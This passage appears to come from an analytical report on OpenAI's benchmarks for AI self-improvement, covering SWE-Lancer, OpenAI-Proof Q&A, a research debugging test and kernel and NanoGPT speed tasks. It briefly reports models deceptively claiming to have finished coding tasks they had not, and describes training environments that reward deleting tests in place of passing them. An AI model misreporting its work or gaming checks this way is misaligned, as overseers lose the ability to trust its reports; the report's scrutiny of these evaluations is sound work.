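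No one else changes the code while the model works, either, as other people and agents would in a real company's repository. OpenAI considers these simultaneous changes enough of a problem to test for them separately. In the GPT-5.4 card, it warned that agents are particularly prone to accidentally destroying work in complex workspaces where users or other agents are making changes.

### Code that passes but would not be merged

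Neither of OpenAI's evaluations scores whether the code is clear, fits the rest of the codebase or will be easy to change later. At most software companies, another engineer considers these qualities before a pull request becomes part of the product, even if it passes the tests.

A study of public code suggests that the omission matters. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four active maintainers from three of the open-source projects behind SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-generated pull requests. Maintainers decide which changes a project accepts, and these four said whether they would accept each change or ask for revisions. They would not have merged many of the changes that passed the benchmark's automatic tests.

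METR had found some of the likely reasons in a smaller study, *Research Update* (2025), in which AI agents from early 2025 attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agents often wrote code that worked but that the project could not easily use as it was. Some submissions lacked adequate tests, and others had problems with formatting or general quality.

These findings do not transfer directly to OpenAI. Its staff may accept rougher code for an experiment that will run only once, and newer models may write cleaner code than those METR tested. A model could also revise its code when reviewers ask for changes, as human engineers routinely do. Still, the studies show that a pass rate on hidden tests does not measure the share of work a model can finish without help.

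Even so, a model whose work needs checking can be very useful. Suppose that an engineer needs four hours to write a change and one hour to check the model's version. If the model succeeds 44% of the time, as o3 did, and the engineer redoes every failure from scratch, the average saving per task is

0.44 × 4 − 1 = 0.76 hours.

If half of the successful changes also needed an hour of cleaning up, the saving would fall to 0.54 hours. It would disappear if checking took 1.76 hours. These numbers are hypothetical because OpenAI's tests do not measure how long checking takes.

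Checking takes longer if the reviewer cannot trust what the model says about its work. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports results on coding tasks with obstacles that the model could not overcome, such as missing hardware. OpenAI classified 47% of o3's responses as deceptive, compared with 17% of the GPT-5 reasoning model's. For instance, a model might claim to have finished a task that it had not. On OpenAI PRs, the same code receives the same score whether the model describes its work honestly or not.

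### What outsiders cannot check

OpenAI publishes no tasks from either test, which is understandable because they contain its private code. But it also doesn't say how many tasks there are, how long they took the original employees, or how often another OpenAI engineer would succeed with the same prompt, though none of these figures would reveal any code. Without the success rate for other engineers, readers can't tell whether 44% was a poor result. The original employee solved every task by definition, but a colleague with only the prompt and one chance to pass hidden tests might fail quite often.

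Small differences in score also mean less when a test has few tasks. The 5-point gap between o3 and o4-mini would be two tasks in a set of 40, which could easily be luck, or 20 tasks in a set of 400. GPT-5.4's slight lead on Monorepo-Bench is uncertain for the same reason.

Anyone can inspect the tasks in a public benchmark and report the broken ones, but only OpenAI can do this for its internal tests. OpenAI could let outside reviewers examine a sample of the tasks under a confidentiality agreement. It has already shared some internal evaluation results with METR to help METR interpret its own results from testing o3 and o4-mini.

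## Paid outside work: the SWE-Lancer freelance tasks

OpenAI has also tested its models on SWE-Lancer, a set of programming jobs from outside the company that freelancers had already completed for pay. OpenAI released it in February 2025. Unlike the research engineer interview, the internal pull requests and OpenAI-Proof Q&A, SWE-Lancer has a published paper and a public set of tasks, so outsiders can run it and look for mistakes.

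The jobs come from Upwork, a website where companies hire freelancers. They all involve the open-source code of one company, Expensify, whose app people use to record and claim work expenses. Prices ranged from $50 for a bug fix to $32,000 for a new feature and totaled $1 million (Miserendino, Wang et al., *SWE-Lancer*, ICML 2025). There were 1,488 jobs, according to the newsletter aimodels-fyi (*What's the best AI model to handle $1 million in freelance software*, 2025), so the average price was about $670.

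### Writing a fix or choosing one

In an *individual contributor* task, the model has to write the code. It receives a description of the problem, with steps to reproduce it and the behaviour the client wants, and a copy of Expensify's code from before the freelancer changed it. Suppose a user edits an expense from $40 to $60 while offline, and the app goes back to $40 when the phone reconnects. The model has to find the cause (perhaps the app fetches the old amount from the server before sending the new one) and fix it.

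OpenAI then applies the model's changes and runs end-to-end tests, which operate the app through a web browser as a user would. For the example above, a test might create an expense, disconnect, edit the amount, reconnect and read the amount on the screen. Professional software engineers wrote the tests by hand, and each set went through three independent reviews. As with the internal pull requests, the model cannot see the tests.

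A unit test usually calls one function and checks its output, so it can reject a good fix that puts the logic somewhere else. An end-to-end test checks only what the user would notice. A partial fix is also less likely to pass, since a program that calculates the right amount but still displays the wrong one will fail. But each end-to-end test has to run the whole application, and a slow page or a lost connection can make a correct solution fail.

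Before submitting its work, the model can try out the app with SWE-Lancer's *user tool*, which rebuilds the app, starts its server and runs a scripted session in a browser. Each use takes three to four minutes on an Apple computer, according to Inspect Evals' *SWE-Lancer*, a version of the test in a collection hosted by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The tool goes through the same steps as the final grading but handles the output differently. Presumably the model sees how the app behaved without learning whether it passed.

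In a *manager* task, the model chooses among several solutions that people proposed for the same problem in the original discussion. It can look through the code before choosing, but it doesn't write any. Its answer counts as correct if it matches the choice of the manager who ran the job.

### The public subset

OpenAI released part of the collection under the name SWE-Lancer Diamond, originally worth $500,800, and used this subset in its system cards. Diamond now contains 265 manager tasks and 198 individual tasks. The number of individual tasks used to be higher, as some of GPT-4o's early scores reveal. The model solved 8.0% of the individual tasks and 37.0% of the manager tasks. It solved 23.3% of all Diamond tasks, according to *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI. If there were already 265 manager tasks and *N* individual ones, then

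0.080*N* + 0.370 × 265 = 0.233 × (*N* + 265),

which gives *N* ≈ 237. OpenAI therefore seems to have dropped about 39 individual tasks.

The likely reason is that some jobs needed the internet. In July 2025, OpenAI added a note to its announcement, *Introducing the SWE-Lancer benchmark* (Miserendino, Wang and colleagues, 2025), saying that tasks in an updated dataset no longer needed an internet connection while running. OpenAI called the connection "a primary source of variability in model performance", so a model could evidently pass or fail the same job depending on the network. OpenAI presumably removed the jobs it could not make work offline.

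The original Diamond subset contained about 502 tasks, a third of the full collection, and accounted for half of the total payout. Its tasks paid about $1,000 on average, well above the overall average, so these public tasks were probably somewhat harder than the rest.

### From 8% to about 80%

When the test came out, the best model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. It solved 26.2% of the individual tasks and 44.9% of the manager tasks in Diamond, earning about $208,000. On the full collection it earned about $403,000 of the $1 million, according to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), a review of AI agents and the tests for them. The review adds that models did better when they could use more computing power while working on a task.

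The models could often find the faulty code but struggled to work out the underlying cause and fix it completely, the technology news site The Decoder reported. In the expense example, a model might make the screen ignore whatever the server sends. The user would then see $60, but the server would still hold $40, so any other device would show the old amount.

In a lay summary of *SWE-Lancer*, the researchers concluded from the low scores that models "do not surpass human performance on real-world software engineering work". That was surely right in early 2025, but the comparison is unusual because the human results come from many freelancers, each of whom chose work that suited them. OpenAI selected completed jobs, so people had solved every job, but it is unclear how many of the 1,488 a single freelancer could have done.

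OpenAI's web-searching agent, deep research, overtook Claude within about a week. Its February 2025 system card reports 46–49% on individual tasks, nearly three times o1's score. The table shows Diamond results that have appeared as numbers in text, including three from early 2026.

| Model | Where reported | Individual tasks | Manager tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Original paper, February 2025 | 8.0% | 37.0% |
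| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Original paper, February 2025 | 26.2% | 44.9% |
| Deep research | System card, February 2025 | 46–49% | 47–51% |
| GPT-4.5 | System card, February 2025 | 20%, or $41,625 | 44%, or $144,500 |
| o1 | System card for o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | Not in text | $137,125 |
| o4-mini | System card, April 2025 | $56,375 | $14,250 at most |
| GPT-5.2 | News article, 2026 | 74.6% | Not given |
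| GPT-5.2-Codex | News article, 2026 | 76.0% | Not given |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | News article, 2026 | 81.4% | Not given |

For the system cards, OpenAI set the models to high reasoning effort and gave them one attempt per job. It warned that scores might vary considerably between runs.

The strangest result is o4-mini's on the manager tasks. It won less than 10% of the money available, since the tasks were worth at least the $144,500 that GPT-4.5 earned from them. Picking at random from five proposals would win about 20% on average. OpenAI explained that o4-mini often misidentified the cause of a bug and so chose the wrong proposal, but poor diagnosis alone shouldn't bring a model far below the level of guessing. Perhaps the wrong proposals were unusually tempting, or o4-mini often failed to give its answer in a usable form, as o3-mini had failed to use its tools on the pull-request test.

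By August 2025, OpenAI had stopped reporting the manager tasks. Its system card for GPT-5 charts only the share of individual tasks solved, using the updated dataset. OpenAI named ChatGPT agent, released the month before, as the best performer, so GPT-5 cannot have solved every task. However, LLM Stats' *SWE-Lancer (IC-Diamond subset)*, an online ranking of models, lists GPT-5 at 100%.

The highest credible score is 81.4%, for GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released on 5 February 2026. This figure comes from *GPT-5.3-Codex*, an article on the programming site DEV, so it is less certain than one from a system card. It is consistent, though, with the 74.6% and 76.0% the article gives for the two previous models. Those two scores differ by about three tasks out of 198, and OpenAI had also found the two models equal on its internal pull requests.

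The dataset change can explain only a small part of the progress since early 2025. Even if deep research had failed all 39 tasks that OpenAI later removed, its score would have risen only from 49% to about 59% without them. Models have clearly become much better at these jobs, unless they have learned the answers.

### Counting tasks and counting dollars

OpenAI's early cards give two results for each model, the share of tasks it solved and the money it earned. These can differ enormously. Consider a model that attempts ten jobs, solves nine that pay $50 each and fails one that pays $32,000. It completes 90% of the tasks, but its share of the money is

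(9 × $50) / (9 × $50 + $32,000) = $450 / $32,450 ≈ 1.4%.

A model that solved only the expensive job would complete 10% of the tasks and earn 98.6% of the money.

Scoring by dollars earned prevents a model from getting a high score by doing many trivial repairs, but it also makes the result depend heavily on a few jobs. The $32,000 feature is one of 1,488 tasks but makes up 3.2% of the total value, as much as 640 of the cheapest fixes. Because the model attempts each job only once, a little luck on expensive tasks could noticeably change its earnings.

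Prices are also an imperfect measure of difficulty, because a company may pay extra when a bug is urgent or few freelancers want the job. They reflect what the work was worth to Expensify, so a $32,000 feature doesn't provide 640 times as much evidence about a model's ability to do AI research as a $50 fix.

The dollar figures can make a model seem better at difficult, expensive work than it is. GPT-4.5 solved 32.6% of all Diamond tasks and earned $186,125, or 37% of the money, but $144,500 of that came from manager tasks. A manager task is priced at what the freelancer received for completing the job, and the model apparently gets credit for the full amount when it picks the right proposal. GPT-4.5 earned only $41,625 on the tasks that required it to write code.

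The share of individual tasks solved, which OpenAI kept when it dropped the other results, is probably the most useful of the figures. On manager tasks, a model is credited with the price of a whole repair for choosing between other people's plans, and a client would be unlikely to pay that much for the choice alone. Random guessing among five proposals would also earn about a fifth of the money available for these tasks.

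### Public answers and faulty tasks

Expensify's code is public, and so are the changes that solved these jobs, so a model could find the solutions on the web or learn them during training. OpenAI wrote in February 2025 that tests with tasks from open-source repositories had "some Internet leakage", and distinguished them from tests whose contents had never been online.

OpenAI appears to have published the only check for this problem on SWE-Lancer. In February 2025, it compared deep research with and without web access and found that browsing made little difference. On individual tasks, the model did slightly worse with browsing. The model was therefore probably not looking up the fixes. As with the interview questions, though, this check cannot detect answers that the model learned in training.

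The Diamond tasks have been public since February 2025, so newer models are more likely to have been trained on the tasks, their fixes and discussions of both. The 81.4% for GPT-5.3-Codex could therefore be too high, though nobody seems to have measured by how much. OpenAI believed later SWE-bench Verified scores were too high for the same reason.

OpenAI could check for contamination using the roughly 1,000 jobs it left out of Diamond. If a model did much better on the public jobs than on unreleased ones of similar difficulty, it would probably have learned something from the public release. The comparison would still miss some contamination, because the fixes for the unreleased jobs are also in Expensify's public code. A more reliable check would use jobs Expensify posted after the model's training data ended.

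Faulty tasks seem to be a smaller problem. Inspect Evals removed three of the 198 individual tasks because of unspecified issues, or 1.5%, compared with the 30% or so that OpenAI estimated were faulty in SWE-bench Pro. However, OpenAI's estimate came from an audit, while Inspect Evals does not mention checking every SWE-Lancer task, so more faults could remain. A model that solves 81.4% of the 198 tasks fails about 37, and the three removed tasks can explain at most three of those failures.

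Inspect Evals has also repeated some of the original tests, but on too few tasks to confirm the results. GPT-4o solved one of 19 individual tasks (5.3%), compared with 8.0% in the paper. It solved 46 of 100 manager tasks, compared with 37.0% in the paper. With 100 tasks, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, so chance or an easier selection of tasks could explain the 9-point difference.

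The answers to the manager tasks are also open to question. The manager's original decision is a sensible guide to which proposal was good, but other proposals may have solved the problem too. The manager may have preferred one because it was simpler or because its author could start sooner. A model that chooses a different proposal gets no credit, even if that proposal would have worked just as well.

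### From expense reports to AI research

OpenAI reported SWE-Lancer in its assessment of AI self-improvement, although none of the work involves AI. One can reasonably argue that it belongs there, because research engineers spend much of their time on ordinary software. The jobs cover a wide range of that work, including new features, interface design, slow programs and bugs. Unlike most exercises written for a test, each job was something that somebody wanted enough to pay for. To succeed, a model has to find its way around a large body of code and repair one part without breaking others, which an assistant at OpenAI would also need to do.

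But all the jobs come from a single product, so a model that has learned from training data, or guesses correctly, how Expensify organises its code has an advantage on every task. An 81% score on 198 repairs to one app is therefore weaker evidence that a model can repair unfamiliar software than the same score on repairs to 198 different programs would be. The app also relies on JavaScript tools, for a language that runs in web browsers, while most machine-learning code is in Python.

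A low SWE-Lancer score is weaker evidence about research ability than it may seem, because a good research engineer who had never built a web app might fail many of these jobs at first and still be very useful to OpenAI. The most relevant result was that models had difficulty finding the cause of a bug, since researchers need that skill whatever language they work in. SWE-Lancer was presumably among the realistic tests that OpenAI cited when it rated o3 and o4-mini below High.

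The high scores of 2026 don't show whether a model can do OpenAI's research either. As with the internal pull requests, someone else has already defined the problem, and no task requires the model to train anything, design an experiment or interpret a noisy result. The manager tasks came a little closer to research because the model had to judge which approach would work, but someone else had supplied the options.

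Finding a bug in an expense app is also easier than finding one in model training, because everybody agrees on what the app should do. If a user enters $60, the screen should show $60. But when a new language model turns out slightly worse than its developers had hoped, the cause may be an error in the training code, a problem with the data, or a wrong idea behind the experiment. An engineer may spend days finding out whether there is anything to fix.

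## Diagnosing past research failures: OpenAI-Proof Q&A and its successor

From 2025 until July 2026, OpenAI used a test called OpenAI-Proof Q&A (OPQA) to see whether its models could find the causes of problems that had delayed its own research. In March 2026, the best model succeeded in fewer than one in ten attempts. OpenAI then switched to a different debugging test, on which GPT-6 Astra scored 78.05% in September. Because the two tests use different problems, the difference between the scores doesn't reliably show how much models improved in those six months.

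### Twenty real bottlenecks

OpenAI-Proof Q&A (OPQA) consists of 20 research and engineering bottlenecks that OpenAI encountered. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI wrote that each one delayed a major project by at least a day, and that some influenced the outcome of large training runs and launches. The benchmark is called "OpenAI-Proof" because each problem took an OpenAI team more than a day to solve. A team of four working eight hours each would put in 32 hours of skilled labour in a day.

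The model works in a container, an isolated computing environment that holds the relevant code and the files the run left behind, such as logs and experiment data. It has to write an explanation of the problem's root cause. OpenAI's examples of problems include unexpected performance regressions, where something becomes slower or worse than it was, strange readings during training, and subtle implementation bugs, where a program calculates the wrong thing without raising an error.

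OpenAI gives no example in the card, but an invented one shows how such a problem could take a day. Suppose that a team trains a language model on several GPUs at once. Each GPU calculates the average error on its own share of the text, and the program averages these results to decide how to adjust the model. This works as long as every GPU handles the same number of words. Then someone changes how the program divides up documents, and one GPU gets 900 words while another gets 100. If the average error is 2 on the first and 4 on the second, the correct average per word is

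(900 × 2 + 100 × 4) / 1,000 = 2.2,

but the program calculates (2 + 4) / 2 = 3. The 100 words in the short share now count for as much as the 900 in the long one. Nothing crashes. The new model simply turns out a little worse than the last one, and the team may suspect the data, the training settings or the hardware long before anyone looks at the averaging code, which hasn't changed in months.

Correcting the code might take five minutes, but to solve this a model would first have to notice that the trouble began when the documents were split differently, work out why that seemingly harmless change mattered, and rule out several other explanations that fit the logs almost as well.

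OPQA starts from a symptom, whereas in the earlier tests someone had already decided what the code should do. The model still doesn't have to notice that there is a problem, because it knows from the start that something went wrong and that someone eventually found out why.

### Who grades a diagnosis?

OpenAI grades each solution pass@1 but does not say who or what does the grading. Hidden tests can't check an explanation written in English, so a grader, possibly a staff member or another language model, has to compare it with the known cause.

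OpenAI used a language model for a related task, checking the factual claims in GPT-5's answers. People who judged the same claims independently agreed with that model 75% of the time, and OpenAI found that it tended to spot errors better than they did. OpenAI gives no comparable figure for OPQA.

Graders can also disagree about whether a diagnosis is correct. In the example above, the right answer is "the program gives too much weight to short shares of text." "The new way of dividing documents made the model worse" is true but doesn't identify the cause, so a strict grader would reject it, while a lenient one might not. Graders could also disagree about a long answer that lists eight possible causes, with the right one sixth. GPT-5's answers were probably long, because OpenAI ran all its Preparedness tests for that card at the model's maximum verbosity.

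Grading errors matter more when scores are very low. If a grader wrongly accepted 2% of incorrect diagnoses, a model that got every diagnosis wrong would score 2%, the same as GPT-5.

### From 2% to 8.33%

The GPT-5 card, published in August 2025, appears to contain the earliest OPQA result. GPT-5's reasoning model scored highest, at 2%. In the GPT-5.4 card, published seven months later, GPT-5.2-Codex scored highest, at 8.33%. The card shows GPT-5.4's own score only in a chart, but it was evidently no higher than GPT-5.2-Codex's.

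GPT-5.5 came out between that card and the one in which OpenAI dropped OPQA. GPT-5.5 probably still scored far below the maximum on the test, since OpenAI gave approaching saturation as a reason for dropping Monorepo-Bench but not OPQA.

The odd figure of 8.33% offers a clue to how OpenAI ran the test. With 20 problems and one attempt at each, every score would be a multiple of 5%. Neither 2% nor 8.33% is, so OpenAI probably averaged several attempts per problem, as it did on SWE-bench Verified, where it averaged four. Now, 8.33% is one-twelfth, and one-twelfth of the attempts is a whole number only if the total is divisible by 12. For 20 problems with equally many attempts at each, the smallest such total is 60, or three attempts per problem:

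5 / 60 ≈ 0.0833.

Three attempts per problem would also explain GPT-5's result, since one success in 60 is 1.67%, which rounds to 2%. This is an inference, because OpenAI does not state the number of attempts, and six per problem would fit both scores equally well. One success on a set of 12 problems would also give 8.33%, but OpenAI gives the set's size as 20 in both cards.

If GPT-5.2-Codex made three attempts at each of the 20 problems, it succeeded five times and failed 55 times. It may have solved five different problems once each, or one problem three times and another twice, so it solved between two and five of the problems at least once. A model that reliably solved the same two problems would be easier to use, because a team could learn which kinds of problem to give it.

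The rise from one success to five is weak evidence of progress by itself. If the two models were equally good and all 120 attempts were independent, six successes would still split between them at least this unevenly about one time in five.

A success rate of 8.33% also means 11 wrong diagnoses for every right one. To check a diagnosis, a team often has to change the code and repeat part of the training. If each check took two hours, the team would expect to spend 24 hours, or three working days, on 12 checks before confirming the right cause. That could be longer than the original delay. Extra attempts wouldn't help with a problem that the model never solves.

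### Impossible problems

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some OPQA problems were "not solvable under test conditions", which had made the overall results harder to interpret. It did not say how many or what was wrong with them.

An OpenAI team had already solved every problem, so the model's difficulty presumably came from what it had to work with. The original team could repeat an experiment with one setting changed, inspect the machines or ask the colleague who wrote the code, while the model had only a container with whatever files someone had put in it. If a faulty chip had corrupted the calculations on one machine, and the surviving logs did not record which machine did what, the model could not have identified the chip by reasoning alone.

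Suppose that 5 of the 20 problems were impossible. A flawless researcher could then score no more than 15/20, or 75%. On the assumption of three attempts per problem, GPT-5.2-Codex would have made 45 of its 60 attempts on solvable problems, and its success rate on those would be

5 / 45 ≈ 11%.

If 10 of the problems were impossible, the rate would be 5/30, or about 17%. It would exceed 50% only if at least 17 of the 20 were impossible, and OpenAI probably wouldn't have described that many as "some".

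The best model therefore almost certainly failed most of the time even on problems it could have solved. The ranking of the models doesn't change either, if they were all tested on the same problems.

But the flaw does change what a higher score would have meant. A model whose score levelled off might already have solved every solvable task, as on SWE-bench Pro, which also has faulty tasks. OpenAI needed to know the highest achievable score before it could choose a sensible indicative threshold for High. If it had chosen 80%, no model could have reached it.

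OpenAI disclosed the flaw eleven months after the GPT-5 card. Low scores probably helped it escape notice, because when every model fails a problem, an impossible problem looks the same as a very hard one. OpenAI could have told them apart by giving the same containers to engineers who had not worked on the original problems. This would also have provided a human score to compare with 8.33%. Neither card includes a human score.

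### The Internal Research Debugging Evaluation

OpenAI replaced OPQA with a larger test, the Internal Research Debugging Evaluation. It uses 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments, which took experienced researchers hours to days to debug. OpenAI summarises the task as finding and resolving the bugs, so a model apparently has to fix them as well as explain them. As with OPQA, OpenAI does not say how it grades the answers.

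OpenAI considers debugging important because bugs waste computing power and slow down the testing of ideas. It also expects debugging to improve earlier than other research skills, because much of the work is searching through large amounts of information and doesn't require new infrastructure. That is plausible, since a model can search logs much faster than a person. But if debugging does improve first, a model with a high score may still be poor at choosing experiments or building the systems they run on.

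Six of the tasks concern *alignment auditing*. The model has to rediscover misaligned behaviour or badly designed training environments that OpenAI found in its own experiments, without being told what to look for. A training environment is a simulated task in which a model practises. A badly designed one might teach a model to cheat by giving it full marks for deleting the tests instead of writing code that passes them. To discover this, an auditor would have to read the environment's code or study the trained model's behaviour, perhaps without any error message or falling score to suggest a problem.

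Open-ended searches like this are prone to false alarms. A model that reported 50 suspicious features of every experiment would often include the real problem. OpenAI does not say whether false alarms count against a model.

The number of tasks is also unclear. OpenAI writes that the test measures debugging on 41 bugs and "also includes" the six auditing tasks, so the total could be 41 or 47. Astra's score seems to cover 41 tasks, because the 78.05% that OpenAI reports in the Astra card is 32 out of 41, while the closest scores out of 47 are 76.6% (36 tasks) and 78.7% (37 tasks). The six auditing tasks are most likely among the 41, which would leave 35 ordinary bugs, but OpenAI may have left the auditing tasks out of the percentage.

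If the six auditing problems are among the 41, the overall score doesn't show how Astra did on each type. It could have solved anywhere from 26 of the 35 ordinary bugs (74%), if it passed all six auditing problems, to 32 (91%), if it failed them all. A separate auditing score would be interesting but very imprecise, because three successes out of six would fit a true success rate of anywhere from about 19% to 81%.

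### Scores from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra

Astra's 78.05% is the only score on this test that OpenAI states as a number in the text of the two cards. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI plotted results at different levels of reasoning effort and wrote that Sol and Terra, the two most capable models in the family, had improved "meaningfully" over GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. In September, it used the same word to describe Astra's improvement over Sol. Sol must therefore have scored below 78.05%, and GPT-5.5 below Sol.

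The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that Sol scored 16.2 points higher than GPT-5.5, but on an index that combines debugging with several other research tasks, so the figure doesn't show how much better Sol was at debugging. If the index were a simple average of five tests, Sol could have gained 16.2 points on each of them, or 61 points on one and 5 on each of the others.

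Astra's own score is uncertain because the test is small. Wilson's method, a standard way to calculate a range for a percentage, works well with small samples. If *p* is the share of tasks solved, *n* the number of tasks and *z* = 1.96 for a 95% range, the limits are

( *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ) / ( 1 + *z*²/*n* ).

With 32 successes in 41 tasks, this gives 0.756 ± 0.124, or about 63% to 88%. If the 41 tasks were a random sample of similar bugs at OpenAI, Astra's success rate on all such bugs would probably lie in that range. But staff presumably picked bugs with a known cause and enough surviving evidence to find it, so Astra might do worse on the bugs researchers meet day to day.

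OpenAI wrote that Astra was still below its indicative threshold for High on this debugging test, but neither the GPT-5.6 card nor the Astra card gives the threshold in its account of the test. Readers know only that it is above 78.05%. OpenAI has been more open about some of its other tests. For a biology test in the GPT-5.4 card, it published a threshold of 36.4% and explained that this was the 80th-percentile score among 12 experts with PhDs, so readers can judge whether the threshold is reasonable.

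How close Astra came to the threshold depends on where the threshold is. Astra would have needed to solve one more task to reach a threshold of 80%, five more for 90%, and seven more for 95%. Since the range calculated above extends to 88%, a different but equally fair selection of 41 bugs might well have put Astra above a threshold of 80% or 85%.

OpenAI wrote in both the GPT-5.6 card in July and the Astra card in September that models "still solve only a subset" of the difficult debugging tasks. This summary is not much help, because it is the same for both models and would be true of any score between 0% and 100%, whereas the actual result for Astra was nine tasks unsolved.

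Some of those nine may be impossible. OpenAI discarded OPQA partly for that reason, but does not say whether anyone has confirmed that all 41 new tasks are solvable under test conditions. Even a few impossible tasks would matter here, because Astra solves most of the rest. If four were impossible, Astra's success rate on the others would be 32/37, or 86%, about eight points above the reported score. On OPQA, excluding a quarter of the problems raised GPT-5.2-Codex's rate by less than three points. If all nine were impossible, Astra would already have the highest possible score, and no model could reach the threshold.

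Leaked answers are another concern, as they were for the internal pull requests, because the corrected code exists inside OpenAI. OpenAI does not mention this in its description of the test. Models failed almost every question on OPQA, so leaks cannot have raised their scores by much, but leaks could account for more of a 78% score.

### Why 8% and 78% do not belong on one scale

The two tests differ too much for their highest scores, 8% in March 2026 and 78% in September, to show that models improved by that much at solving OpenAI's hard research problems.

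| | OpenAI-Proof Q&A | Internal Research Debugging Evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 20 research and engineering bottlenecks | 41 bugs from research experiments, probably including 6 auditing tasks |
| Time the originals took | More than a day for a team | Hours to days for experienced researchers |
| What the model must do | Explain the root cause | Find and resolve the bug |
| Impossible problems | Some, number not published | None reported |
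| Highest score stated in the cards' text | 8.33% (GPT-5.2-Codex) | 78.05% (GPT-6 Astra) |

The difference in how long the problems took people could alone produce a large gap in scores. A model that could solve every problem that took people less than eight hours, and none that took longer, would score 0% on OPQA, where every problem took a team more than a day. If 25 of the 41 tasks in the newer test took under eight hours, the same model would score 61% on that test.

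Other differences could make the newer test harder or easier. Having to fix a bug as well as explain it should make it harder. But a model that can run its corrected code may find that its explanation was wrong and try another. It's not clear whether models could test their ideas this way on OPQA, where they only had to submit an explanation.

Comparisons within a single test are safer. The best score on OPQA rose by about six points between August 2025 and March 2026, which could be chance. On the debugging test, OpenAI described the improvements from two successive releases as meaningful, presumably on the same 41 tasks. The debugging results are better evidence that models are learning to find faults in research code.

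OpenAI ran GPT-5.4 on both tests, so its scores can be used to estimate how much of the 70-point gap comes from the change of test. GPT-5.4 scored no more than 8.33% on OPQA. If it scored 40% on the debugging test, for example, more than 30 of the 70 points would come from the change of test rather than from better models.

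## Open-ended tasks scored by measured improvement

Besides the debugging evaluation, OpenAI introduced four open-ended tests with GPT-5.6. In KernelGen 1P, NanoGPT and PostTrainBench Lite, the model tries to improve something that already works, and its score depends on the size of the improvement. In MLE-Bench Revised, it competes against a set of strong solutions. None of the four tests has a known fault to find or an earlier code change to reproduce.

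This kind of scoring gives partial credit. A training program that runs 10% faster than before earns some credit, even if an expert could have doubled its speed, whereas on the internal pull requests, a change that failed one hidden test out of five earned none. A model can also find an improvement that nobody at OpenAI has thought of. But a score is hard to interpret without knowing what counts as 0% and 100%, which differs from test to test.

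### The published scores

The GPT-5.6 card presents the results as charts. Figures for three of the four tests come from OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-5.6* (2026), which also gives debugging scores of 68.3% for Sol and 50% for GPT-5.5.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelGen 1P | 29.3% | 22.4% | 49.2% | 61.1% | "Performs strongly"; no figure in text |
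| NanoGPT | 2.65% | 1.66% | 14.5% | 9.69% | Above Sol; no figure in text |
| PostTrainBench Lite | 38.8% | 29.6% | 51.5% | 50.3% | Chart only |
| MLE-Bench Revised | Chart only | Chart only | Chart only | Chart only | Chart only |

OpenAI described Astra's kernel result in the same words it had used about Sol two months earlier. The score tables in *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement for the model, leave out self-improvement. OpenAI reported only the debugging test and KernelGen 1P for the smaller GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. GPT-6 Sol did worse on kernels than GPT-5.6 Sol.

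In the text of the two cards, OpenAI mentions a High threshold only for the debugging test. It presumably has thresholds for these four tests too, since the Preparedness Framework calls for them, but readers can't tell whether 61.1% on KernelGen 1P is close to High or far below it.

OpenAI also combines its research tests into an "RSI Index", on which Sol scored 57.9%, Luna 41.9% and GPT-5.5 41.7%. The index cannot be a simple average of the five tests, because Luna, given its other four scores, would have needed about 105% on MLE-Bench Revised to average 41.9%. OpenAI must weight the tests unequally, rescale some of the scores or use a different set of tests.

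### KernelGen 1P: faster code for OpenAI's own hardware

A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on an AI chip, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. Training repeats the same operations an enormous number of times, so faster kernels make it cheaper without changing what the model learns.

Suppose a program has to double each of a million numbers and then add 1 to each. With two kernels, the chip reads the numbers from memory, writes the doubled values back, reads them again and writes the final results, which makes four million transfers. One kernel that does both steps needs only two million. If moving data takes longer than the arithmetic, as it often does, the combined kernel finishes in about half the time.

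In KernelGen 1P, the model writes kernels for hardware that OpenAI calls "first-party", meaning its own. OpenAI provides a programming environment, reference materials, and tests of correctness and speed. The model has to produce a kernel that gives the right results and then make it faster than a baseline. Presumably, much less public code exists for this hardware than for Nvidia's chips, so a model can rely less on examples from its training data.

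OpenAI doesn't publish the scoring formula or the number of kernels. If the score measures time saved, 61.1% means Sol's kernels took 38.9% of the baseline time, making them about 2.6 times as fast. If it measures the share of kernels that were correct and faster, Sol may have made each only slightly faster. Sol scored more than twice as high as GPT-5.5, a larger gain in points than on the other two tests with published figures.

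Of the four tests, this one is probably closest to work OpenAI could use immediately, since a good kernel for its own chips could go straight into its systems. The benefit depends on the kernel's share of the total running time. Doubling the speed of a kernel that takes up 10% of a training run shortens the run by 5%.

### NanoGPT: faster training of a small model

NanoGPT is a small, public program for training a language model, and programmers compete to make it faster in what they call a speedrun. In OpenAI's version, the model being tested gets one Nvidia H100 chip and a working training program. It can rewrite the code and change settings such as the learning rate, which controls how strongly each batch of text adjusts the small model being trained. The run is timed until the small model predicts unseen text well enough to reach a target perplexity.

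The score is the fraction of the baseline time that the model saves:

score = (*t*_baseline − *t*_trial) / *t*_baseline,

limited to the range from 0 to 1. A slower program scores 0, and only instant training would score 1. OpenAI puts the best human solution at 72.38%. If the baseline took 60 minutes, that solution would take

60 × (1 − 0.7238) ≈ 16.6 minutes.

On the same assumption, GPT-5.5's score corresponds to 58.4 minutes, Sol's to 54.2 and Terra's to 51.3. OpenAI probably averaged several attempts, so individual attempts may have differed considerably from these figures. For example, Sol would also score 9.69% if it saved 29% of the time in one attempt out of three and nothing in the others.

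These percentages depend heavily on the baseline. If OpenAI had started with a slower program that took 120 minutes, Sol's 54.2 minutes would have scored 55% instead of 9.69%, while the human score would have risen only to 86%. A score below 10% may therefore mean that the supplied program was already fairly good. OpenAI does not say how long the supplied program takes.

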